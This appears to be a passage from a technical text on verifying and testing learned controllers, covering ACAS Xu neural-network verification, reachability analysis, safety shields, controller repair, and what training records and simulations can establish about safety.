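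### The ACAS Xu table and its networks

Reluplex's main test was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which developers intend as the successor to TCAS II. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn weakly left or right (1.5 degrees per second), turn strongly left or right (3 degrees per second), or do nothing ("clear of conflict").

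Its designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a table with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together they take up less than 3 MB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the networks also run faster and alert the aircraft earlier.

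*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that the networks Reluplex checked were prototypes trained on an early version of the table. The Reluplex researchers wrote ten properties and, for each network a property applied to, searched for an input that violated the property.

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a violation | Networks timed out |
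|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
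| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other properties of single networks | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing time. The researchers accepted the 35 violations in the second row because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A solver can find such inputs, but people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. The violation after "weak left" was a real error. The network's output for that input did not match the table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

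Reluplex also tested robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For three of them, it proved that the network gives the same advisory throughout the largest neighbourhood tested. For the other two, that neighbourhood contained an input with a different advisory.

Engineers can also check a network by running it on every input it can receive, without reasoning about its internals. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, make this possible by rounding each input to a value on a grid before it reaches the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to run. The results are exact, even allowing for rounding error in the network's arithmetic, if the check runs the same implementation as the aircraft. They apply to a controller that includes the rounding step. The method suits ACAS Xu, where each network has five inputs,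 but there are too many possible camera images to enumerate.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

Engineers have to analyse the closed loop to show that the network's actions prevent collisions. Even if a proof shows that the network outputs a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, whether the turn prevents a collision also depends on how far the aircraft travels while turning and on what the network outputs a second later.

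The usual method is *reachability analysis*. A program starts with the set of all permitted starting states, calculates every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats. It can rarely calculate these sets exactly, so it uses larger sets that are certain to contain them. If no set includes a failure state, the closed loop is safe for the steps calculated. If a new set also lies inside the previous one, the loop is safe indefinitely. If a set includes a failure state, the machine may still be safe, because the enlarged sets also contain states it can never reach.

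Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation, which counts as a near mid-air collision. For each group of these states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible advisory. They rounded the earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on them, and kept only those for which the networks gave that advisory. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which would rule out any collision in that group, or until they found a path to a collision from outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.

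Bak and Tran's assumptions favoured the system. The intruder flew in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the program usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. When they replayed these paths on the original networks, without rounding, the near collisions still happened.

In one case the intruder was following the aircraft. The aircraft was already moving off the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into danger. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the error. An engineer who grouped circumstances by direction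 would have put both angles in the same situation.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. They checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved that the system with rounding was safe when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They point out that such a proof does not cover the original networks. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the original networks had a near collision at 964.1 feet per second.

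Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. In batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions per batch. When the aircraft were converging vertically, a hundred batches produced about seven in total. In the same-altitude failures that simulation found, the own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a failure at 882.

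### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

The networks imitate the table worst in the states that call for a manoeuvre, where accuracy matters most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that they give the table's advisory in only about 57% to 70% of these states. A good average score can hide this, because the networks do better in states where the right advice is to do nothing.

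Some researchers therefore keep part of the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid that looks up the current input in a small stored extract of the table. If the input is there, the system uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

An earlier version of this hybrid covered part of ACAS Xu, with fixed speeds and no vertical separation. Its developers divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's entries for every box where the tools could not confirm this. In one version, the network agreed with the table 95.4% of the time, and the stored entries took up 162 kB, compared with 122 MB for the network.

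Christensen and colleagues built new hybrid versions for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of the ACAS X family. HCAS advises on turns, and VCAS on climbing and descending. The HCAS tables have about 2.2 million points and the VCAS tables about 36 million. They ran the networks on every point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In the best designs, the networks were right for at least 97% of points. The hybrid, made up of the networks and the stored corrections, was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

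Christensen and colleagues used the same data for training and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it's reasonable here because the network only has to reproduce a known table and they check every entry. The HCAS networks made more errors than the VCAS ones, and they suggest that one reason is again the jump between −180 and 180 degrees.

The new check covers less than the earlier one in one respect. It tests only grid points, whereas a proof for a box covers every input inside it. Christensen and colleagues write that training and testing covered every possible scenario, but this is true only of the grid, and real aircraft will almost never be exactly on a grid point. If the system rounds its inputs to the grid, the guarantee applies to the rounded inputs. If it doesn't, the network could give a wrong advisory between two grid points where it was right.

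An advisory can also agree with the table and still be unsafe, because the hybrid will exactly reproduce any dangerous entry in the table. Kurd and Kelly's criteria have the same weakness. Bak and Tran found near collisions, but they analysed the networks, so their result doesn't show whether the table is safe. To show that the hybrid prevents collisions, somebody would have to analyse the table in closed loop too.

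### Choosing within a proved set of actions

Engineers can prove that a set of actions is safe and let the learned controller choose from it, instead of proving that one learned action is safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The same calculation works for a warehouse vehicle approaching a closed door.

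Let d be the distance to the door, v the vehicle's speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between decisions. The vehicle can still stop in time if

v²/2B ≤ d.

Braking is always in the safe set as long as this condition holds. Accelerating is in the safe set only if the vehicle could accelerate until its next decision and still stop afterwards:

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ d.

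Suppose the vehicle is moving at 1 m/s, accelerates at 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every half second. The left side is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.5625 = 1.1875, so the vehicle may accelerate only if the door is at least about 1.19 metres away.

The proof shows that the stopping condition holds at the start, that it implies the vehicle has not reached the door, and that every permitted action preserves it. Braking preserves it because the distance the vehicle needs to stop shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. Accelerating preserves it because the second formula already allows for the extra speed and distance. By induction, the vehicle never hits the door, whichever permitted action it takes at each decision.

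A *shield* is a program that makes this check while the vehicle is running. If the learned controller commands acceleration when the second formula is false, the shield makes the vehicle brake instead. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller selects actions, so engineers can retrain it for speed or energy use without redoing the proof.

If the braking rate is uncertain, a fixed shield must be designed for the lowest plausible value, which makes the vehicle slow and cautious. Feng and colleagues instead update the shield using measurements taken as the machine operates. In their example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the requested acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. Suppose measurements from the warehouse vehicle show that θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s². If the controller requests braking at 2 m/s², the vehicle brakes at 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 m/s²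 or more. As further measurements narrow these limits, the shield can permit more actions. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

### Random choices by a quadcopter

If every action in the set preserves safety, the controller doesn't have to be deterministic. Two 2026 studies tested this on a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. In one, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), a neural network repeatedly chose from a fixed set of conventional flight controllers that differed in how strongly they corrected errors. The study compared four ways of choosing from that set, using 40 ten-second flights for each.

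| How the policy chose | Largest pitch angle (radians) | Average number of switches per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest score | 0.314 | 27 |
| At random 10% of the time | 0.314 | 206 |
| At random 30% of the time | 0.320 | 515 |
| Always at random | 0.328 | 987 |

Pitch is how far the drone tilts forwards or backwards. The largest pitch angle was about 18.0 degrees for the deterministic policy and 18.8 degrees for the fully random one, and no flight ended in an unsafe state. The random policy did not bind each situation to a fixed action, so determinism was not needed to keep the pitch within these limits. Determinism did help performance, as the deterministic policy earned the highest reward.

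The proof in this first study does not fully support the result, however, because it shows only that each controller is stable if the drone keeps using it. Controllers that are stable alone can be unstable when a policy switches between them. Suppose the drone has two errors, x and y. Controller 1 sets x to twice the old value of y and sets y to zero. Controller 2 sets y to twice the old value of x and sets x to zero. Either one, used twice in a row, removes both errors. But if the drone starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and alternates between them, beginning with Controller 1, the larger error grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

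In the tests, the drone also had to keep each controller for a minimum time before switching, which can prevent this kind of growth. Forty flights without a failure therefore don't show that the set would be safe under arbitrary switching.

The follow-up, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, closes this gap in the proof. It uses a single measure of the drone's total error,

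V(z) = zᵀPz,

where z lists 14 errors in quantities such as position and speed, and P is a matrix of weights. The researchers found one P that works for all 81 controllers in their set. Whichever controller is active, V cannot rise above a fixed limit once it is below it, and switching doesn't change V because it changes neither z nor P. The drone therefore stays within the limit however the policy chooses, even at random. They also simulated 700 flights that started with V at between 5% and 90% of the limit, including flights with random choices, and V never exceeded the limit.

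Finding a common P is harder than showing that each controller is stable. The researchers tried a second set of 81 controllers, each stable on its own, and the same calculation failed to find a P that worked for all of them. Another kind of proof might still have succeeded.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers have to change the controller. Blocking the last action before a failure may not help, because the fault may have come several steps earlier, as when the vehicle proceeded towards the pallet. Retraining might remove that fault, but it changes the whole policy and can introduce new ones.

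*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) proposes ReachECO, a repair method for controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells and take one action throughout each cell. The uniformity hypothesis therefore holds by construction for the choice of action within each cell.

ReachECO uses forward reachability analysis until it finds a group of states that could lead to a failure at the next step. It then looks for a different action for that group. If no action it tries is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a sequence of two safe actions, then back another step for a sequence of three, and so on. Once it has found safe sequences for all the failures, a solver chooses one action for each cell. This can be difficult because one sequence may require "stop" in a cell where another requires "steer around". If a choice of actions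 satisfies every sequence, ReachECO changes the cells concerned and checks the controller again.

Kresse and colleagues prove that if ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the permitted starting states reaches a failure within the stated number of steps. If the reachable sets have stopped growing, the guarantee has no time limit. The proof assumes that the calculated sets contain every state the machine could reach, at each decision and between decisions.

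ReachECO returns "unknown" when it has gone back to the starting states and still can't find a safe sequence, when the sequences from the starting states need different actions in the same cell, or when the solver fails to reach an answer. A safe controller may still exist, because the enlarged sets may include failures that could never happen, or the method may not have tried the right actions. ReachECO is certain to find a repair if some controller using the actions it tries would pass the check and the solver doesn't run out of time.

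Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Given only the states that counted as a collision, ReachECO repaired all five learned controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe with no time limit. Retraining with another method for 200,000 further steps left every controller with some failures in simulation.

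In another task, a car had to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues say the possible collisions could be rare events the simulations missed or could come from the enlarged sets, so the failed proof did not show that the original controller was dangerous.

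A repaired controller is like a shield with overrides worked out in advance, and it needs no extra safety check while it runs. But the method has been shown only for machines that a few numbers can describe. Kresse and colleagues call extending it to more complex machines the most important challenge. The method also cannot directly repair an ordinary neural network, because the network has no cells with a single known action.

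### What the proofs assume about the world

All of these proofs are about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, including the set of starting states. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, which had to dock a spacecraft, passed without repair. It had no failures in simulations that started in the permitted region, but it failed in 4.4% of runs that started from a wider area.

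The model also has to account for what happens between time steps. Bak and Tran checked for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close at 2,400 feet per second, so they can pass through the danger zone, which is 1,000 feet across, in 0.42 seconds. A once-a-second check could miss this near collision. Bak and Tran say they could extend their analysis to continuous time by using larger sets, as Kresse and colleagues do when they calculate every state between decisions.

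Sensors and motors may also behave differently from the model. The proof in the second quadcopter study assumes an exact model of the drone, motors that never reach their limits and sensor readings without delay. When the researchers delayed the readings by 60 milliseconds, the policies that used the proved set still had no unsafe flights, while a learned policy that used the other 81 controllers was safe in only 2% of flights. At 100 milliseconds, no policy was safe, although the proof was still valid. Tsai and colleagues say that their proof does not cover delays, so the good results at 60 milliseconds are only experimental evidence.

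Engineers also have to assume limits on how people move, for example that they walk at no more than 2 m/s and never jump down from the racks. Without such limits, a worst-case analysis would treat every moving state as unsafe, because a person could appear anywhere at any moment. The limits have to be strict enough to leave the vehicle room to move, but if they rule out things people might really do, the proof leaves out accidents that could happen.

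Moldovan and Abbeel show that using an average model can also be dangerous when the truth is uncertain. Suppose the vehicle enters a storeroom whose exit door is either always unlocked or always locked, with equal probability. An average model gives each attempt to open the door a 50% chance of success, so it predicts that the vehicle will get out if it keeps trying. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the vehicle can never leave.

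The shield for the closed door depends in the same way on the braking rate B. With the same numbers as before, the shield lets a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s accelerate when the door is 1.875 metres away. Half a second later the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and has 1 metre left, exactly the distance it needs to stop at the assumed braking rate of 2 m/s². If a wet floor halves that rate, it needs 2 metres and hits the door. The engineers need to measure the braking rate with the vehicle's heaviest load on the wettest floor it will meet before they put a value for B into the formula.

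## What training records can and cannot establish

Developers often support a claim about a learned controller by describing how they trained it. They may report that the vehicle trained for ten million steps, met every situation on a list and finished with a high reward. Training produces these records anyway, so collecting them takes little extra work. But they describe a policy that was still changing, and an assessor needs to know about the final policy.

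| Record | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to each situation | Training reached the situation | What the controller learned there |
| Situation-action pairs tried | Training had some experience of what the action leads to | Whether the final policy chooses the right action |
| Reward over time | The score improved, or stopped improving | Whether a high score means safe behaviour |
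| Violations, such as collisions | These failures can happen, and where | How often the finished controller fails |
| Versions, settings and random seeds | Which training run produced the installed controller | How another run would turn out |

### Why visits matter

Visits matter most clearly for a controller that stores its estimates in a lookup table. The standard way to train one is *tabular Q-learning*. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated total of future reward after taking action a in situation s. Each time the vehicle tries a in s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, the algorithm makes the change

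Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets how far one experience moves the estimate and γ, for example 0.9, is the weight on later rewards.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the vehicle meets a blocked doorway for the first time, with every estimate still at zero. It happens to stop, which is correct, but loses 1 point for the delay. The estimate for "stop" falls to −0.1. The other three actions are still at zero, so the vehicle now prefers one of them, perhaps steering into the door frame. The record would show that the vehicle met the situation in training and tried the correct action, yet it has learned to avoid that action.

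More tries would correct this. The proofs that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy assume that α shrinks at a suitable rate and that training tries every action in every situation infinitely often, which no finite record can satisfy. In practice, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), training must sample state-action pairs "often enough". Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, add that assuming such complete coverage may be unreasonable where safety matters, because the machine must never enter some states. For example, a real vehicle can't keep driving at people to refine an estimate.

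Visit counts are better evidence about the consequences of an action than about the policy. For each state-action pair, Mitta and colleagues count how often each next state followed, and they use these counts to calculate both a risk and a margin of uncertainty. Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, and the counts start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After eight tries without a failure, the estimated risk is 10%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. After 98 tries with nine failures, the estimated risk is still 10%, but the standard deviation is only 3 points, a difference that would be lost if the record gave only the estimated risk.

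### A situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes

If a situation arises in a fraction p of training episodes, and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes never include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Imrie and colleagues planned to train their delivery vehicle for 500 episodes at first. If a situation arises in one episode in 1,000, the chance that all 500 episodes miss it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. It takes about 4,600 episodes to have a 99% chance of including it at least once.

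A particular action in that situation is rarer still. Many algorithms explore by choosing an action at random a small part of the time. If the vehicle has four actions and chooses at random 4% of the time, it takes each action other than the one currently rated best 1% of the time. If it makes one decision each time the situation arises, it tries a given one of those other actions about once in 100,000 episodes, and needs about 460,000 episodes for a 99% chance of trying it at least once.

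Real records contain less independent experience than these numbers suggest. *Learning to Play* points out that successive training states often differ by a single action, so a long record may cover only a small part of the state space. Engineers should count encounters rather than timesteps, because ten thousand timesteps with a person ahead could come from forty encounters.

As in testing, the vehicle's own choices affect what it meets, so one that learns to avoid doors will stop meeting blocked doorways, however long training continues. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes this as a known failure of robots that train on their own successes, and checks for it by plotting the starting states from which the robot succeeded. The area inside the outline of these points grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds of training, so the robot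 was still reaching new states, but an outline can grow and still have holes inside it.

Engineers can use the states that appear only once or twice in a training record to estimate how many states it missed. If the record contains S different states, f₁ of them once and f₂ twice, a common estimate of the total is S + f₁²/(2f₂). *StateCraft* (2026) applies this formula to recordings of a program clicking through computer folders. The recordings contain 5,615 different states, 890 of them once and 530 twice, so the estimated total is about 6,362, of which the recordings cover about 88%. The paper warns that this does not establish coverage of every reachable state. The estimate covers only states that the same way of exploring would eventually find. For example, if a warehouse simulator has no forklifts, counting the rare states in its records will not reveal that forklifts are missing.

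### From visited situations to unvisited ones

Training a neural network on one situation also changes its actions in others, because it has no separate entry for each situation as a table does. It may therefore act correctly in a situation that never appeared in training, or incorrectly in one that appeared often. The convergence proofs for tables don't cover neural networks.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much unvisited cases could cost. They consider *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions since the start of a task. Suppose the policy is perfect on every history that training included and could do anything on the rest. If d is the share of time it spends in unvisited histories, with later steps counting for less, it falls short of the best possible total reward by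 at most

d × Vmax / (1 − γ),

where Vmax is the largest possible total. With γ = 0.9 and at most 1 point per step, Vmax is 10 and the limit is 100d. At d = 1% the policy could lose 1 point out of 10. At 10% the limit is the full 10 points, so it guarantees nothing. Even a small limit applies only to an average, which a rare fatal collision may hardly change.

There are infinitely many possible histories, so no finite training run can visit them all. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that the controller must treat many histories as equivalent, which reintroduces the uniformity hypothesis.

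*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) tested what happens when training omits actions but not states. Its networks learned small artificial tasks with four actions in each state. For some networks, training withheld one or two actions in every state, so a count of visited states would have shown no gap. Nine networks trained on every state-action pair made no observed errors, while those trained with pairs withheld did substantially worse on those pairs. This result does not provide a failure rate for vehicles.

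Counting states and counting state-action pairs also give different results for a much larger record. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a company's purchasing log of about 1.6 million events, treating each next step as an action. They described the state of a purchase at three levels of detail.

| States | State-action pairs | Share of the log in states seen under 1,000 times | Share of the log in pairs seen under 1,000 times |
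|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 498 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 190 | 1,217 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| 668 | 3,262 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

Pal and Bhattacharya found that defining states in more detail left each state with less support in the same log, and that state-action pairs always had less support than states. They also tested a simulated agent on later purchases, but it handed over to a person in any state seen fewer than 50 times. The test therefore doesn't show how often the agent would make wrong decisions in those states.

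More coverage in training does not always improve performance in new situations. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a goal in 200 simulated layouts of four rooms and tested them on 200 layouts whose states could not occur in training. They measured the share of reachable state-action pairs that each method explored, across 20 seeds. One method kept exploring throughout training and covered more pairs than their own method, which explored only at the start of each episode and then trained on what followed. The method with more coverage did worse on the new layouts, and its estimates of future reward were less accurate. Weltevrede and colleagues think the less accurate estimates explain the worse performance, but say their results don't fully isolate the effect.

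Some gaps remain however long training lasts. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that if the training environment never combines certain objects, more exploration there cannot reach the combination, and the network's estimates for it are highly unreliable. A simulator that has doors and obstacles but never puts an obstacle in a doorway would have this problem.

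Coverage percentages for raw sensor readings have the same weakness as the counts of pairs and triples in tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures that divide the possible values of each reading into sections and count the sections covered, singly or in combinations. With 48 range readings and ten sections each, a record could cover all 480 sections but almost none of the 10⁴⁸ full combinations.

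### Forgetting and out-of-date outcomes

A network can also lose what it learned from a visit. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular spaces, two kinds of diagonal space, and parallel parking. With PPO, success on each earlier task fell by an average of 0.904, or about 90 percentage points, between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole run. This loss would not appear in a visit count, which would still include the 500,000 steps of perpendicular parking.

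Another algorithm, SAC, kept its skill at perpendicular parking for longer. SAC stores past experience and trains on it again. Its store held a million steps, and its performance on the first task began to fall at around 1.25 million steps, after newer experience had started to replace the old. A penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks helped PPO only a little, with a best result of −0.764. When Nolle and colleagues instead chose one of the four tasks at random for each episode, all the algorithms did about as well as when they learned each task separately. So the engineers should record when visits happened as well as how many and, for algorithms like SAC, what the store contained at the end of training.

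*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns of a similar risk when developers try to repair a controller by training it further on recorded crashes.

The outcomes in a training log also go out of date as the policy changes. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran logged episodes from three simulated tasks with the final agent. Logged passes became failures in 20 of 4,547 parking episodes, 406 of 10,658 walking-robot episodes and 291 of 5,162 driving episodes. Many failures also became passes, but in the driving task the overall failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. A logged pass is a result for an earlier policy, so engineers have to rerun the case with the installed policy before counting it in that policy's favour.

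Old logs are still useful for deciding what to test. Xu and colleagues trained a model on such logs to predict which cases would fail. In a parking task, their best method found an average of 14.5 new failures in 50 tests, compared with 0.5 for random testing.

### Data properties for a training plan

For networks that learn from labelled examples, assessors can examine the data before training starts. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses four properties for this and illustrates them with a road-sign detector. Imrie and colleagues apply the same properties to reinforcement learning, where a training plan takes the place of a fixed data set.

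| Property | Road-sign data | Training plan for the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera and show UK signs | Simulated readings resemble those from the installed sensors |
| Accuracy | Each marked box contains the whole sign | The simulated vehicle brakes and turns as the real one does |
| Balance | Each sign has the same number of examples | Training returns to rare situations often enough |
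| Completeness | Examples include every viable combination of rain, fog, glare and so on | The simulator can produce every listed situation |

In the road-sign example, the checks show that the images came from Germany, so some of the signs don't exist on UK roads, and that too few images show heavy rain. The team removes the irrelevant images and adds synthetic rain. The warehouse engineers can also check their simulator in advance, but they can't fully check balance then, because the vehicle's choices affect which situations it meets. Imrie and colleagues note that the reward function, which the team designs later, affects this too. The engineers therefore have to check balance again in the training record.

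Random placement can still cover situations unevenly. If the simulator includes each of the four warehouse factors independently with probability 10%, the empty aisle makes up 66% of cases, while a blocked doorway with both a person and another vehicle present makes up one in 10,000. The engineers could instead start the same number of episodes in each of the sixteen situations. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) takes a similar approach with simulated cars, making dangerous scenarios a significant part of training. The failure rate during such training no longer estimates the rate in service, because the mix of situations is different.

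Imrie and colleagues plan to place every object at random and, to encourage exploration, to let episodes run for 500 timesteps, twice the vehicle's energy limit. For each episode they record the reward, whether and when the vehicle reached its goal, any collision, and the time spent in zones that might harm its cargo. They do not plan to record the vehicle's starting distance from the obstacle. Starts close to the obstacle later caused the vehicle to fail verification, and without that distance nobody can tell from the record whether training had included too few of them.

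### High reward as evidence

A rising reward curve shows that training is improving whatever the reward measures. Imrie and colleagues advise assuming that the curve shows little about the agent's behaviour beyond whether the agent is learning and whether learning has levelled off.

Total reward cannot establish whether a policy meets the separate limits on collisions and harmful zones. The reward function subtracts 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for each timestep in a harmful zone. Over 100 missions, a policy that collides 20 times and never enters a zone loses 200 points. A policy that never collides but spends 20 timesteps in zones on every mission also loses 200. If both earn the same reward for progress, their totals are identical, but the first breaks the 10% limit on collisions and the second meets both limits.

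A reward can also favour unwanted behaviour, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a case from training simulated cars in which the collision rate alone would be misleading. Under a reward with a simple penalty for collisions, the collision rate was only 0.083, but the car had learned to avoid collisions by barely moving, travelling about 14 metres per episode and completing 26% of its route. Under another reward, the car had a collision rate of 0.293 and the highest average speed of the designs compared, about 25 km/h.

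A flat training curve is weak evidence too. In Nolle and colleagues' experiments, PPO's success rate at parallel parking levelled off at around 60%, even when training ran twice as long. Adjusting the algorithm's settings didn't raise it to 100% either, and the researchers had to change the reward. The curve had flattened because the controller could improve no further with the original reward.

Engineers should plot compliance with each safety requirement separately from the reward. They should also plot measures such as distance travelled, which would help show whether the controller has learned a trivial solution.

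### Different seeds, different controllers

Training uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights, choose exploratory actions and vary the episodes. Changing the seed for these numbers can produce a very different controller from the same code. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap.

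Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance varied between training runs on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs of each algorithm on each task. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, a developer who trained five controllers would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

Common summaries can hide such failures. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score zero. The mean is 560 with a standard error of about 37, and the range within one standard error of the mean, 523 to 597, contains none of the runs. The range within one standard deviation, about 193 to 927, still excludes the failures. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, which here are 0 and 800. On 21 tasks that all the algorithms could learn to some extent, the gap between these percentiles late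 in training averaged 33% of the possible range for PPO, 25% for SAC and 11% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings. In their comparison experiments with ordinary supervised learning, the gap was at most 5%.

Results from real robots are more mixed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several kinds of robot-arm policy to copy human demonstrations. For one kind, four policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10, and differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. For another kind, results varied between seeds no more than chance would explain.

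Recording the seed may not be enough to repeat a run. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs of a simulated hovering task with the same seed produced identical weights. But *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), which trained networks to choose investments, repeated one configuration with the same seed on the same device and got returns from 83% below the benchmark to 307% above it. The cause was again the order of arithmetic on the graphics processor, which produced small differences that grew over 1,200 episodes. Forcing a fixed order makes runs repeatable but slower. The engineers should keep the trained weights, because retraining may not reproduce them.

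*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence", which is right for a claim about a training method. But a warehouse installs one controller, and its safety does not depend on how other seeds turned out. Variation between seeds still matters to the assessor because test results for one controller don't carry over to another, even one trained with the same code and settings.

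When developers train many controllers and keep the one that tests best, its test results can also understate its true failure rate. Suppose they train 20 controllers, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and test each one 50 times. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of them fails no more than once, an apparent failure rate of 2% or less. The developers would choose that one, so the verification team needs new trials that weren't used in the choice to estimate its true failure rate.

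## What simulation can and cannot establish

Once the developers have settled on a controller, a verification team can test it on thousands of new missions in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues did this with the delivery vehicle from the first section and published the results of each batch of tests. They were demonstrating AMLAS-RL, their method for building a safety argument around a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The test results support less than they seem to, so this section examines them before a later section covers the argument.

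### A delivery vehicle that passed on average

The vehicle starts each mission with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. It must meet the three requirements from the first section: reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions (SR1), spend no more than 20 timesteps of any mission in zones that might harm its cargo (SR2), and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions (SR3).

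The developers planned an initial 500 training episodes, followed by 1,000 trials of their own. When the vehicle passed these trials, the verification team tested it again and built a mathematical model from 5,000 further trials.

| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, random placement | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
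| Verification, random placement | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starting 0.2–0.3 metres from the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

(The 7.56% can't be exact, because it isn't a whole number of trials out of 1,000.)

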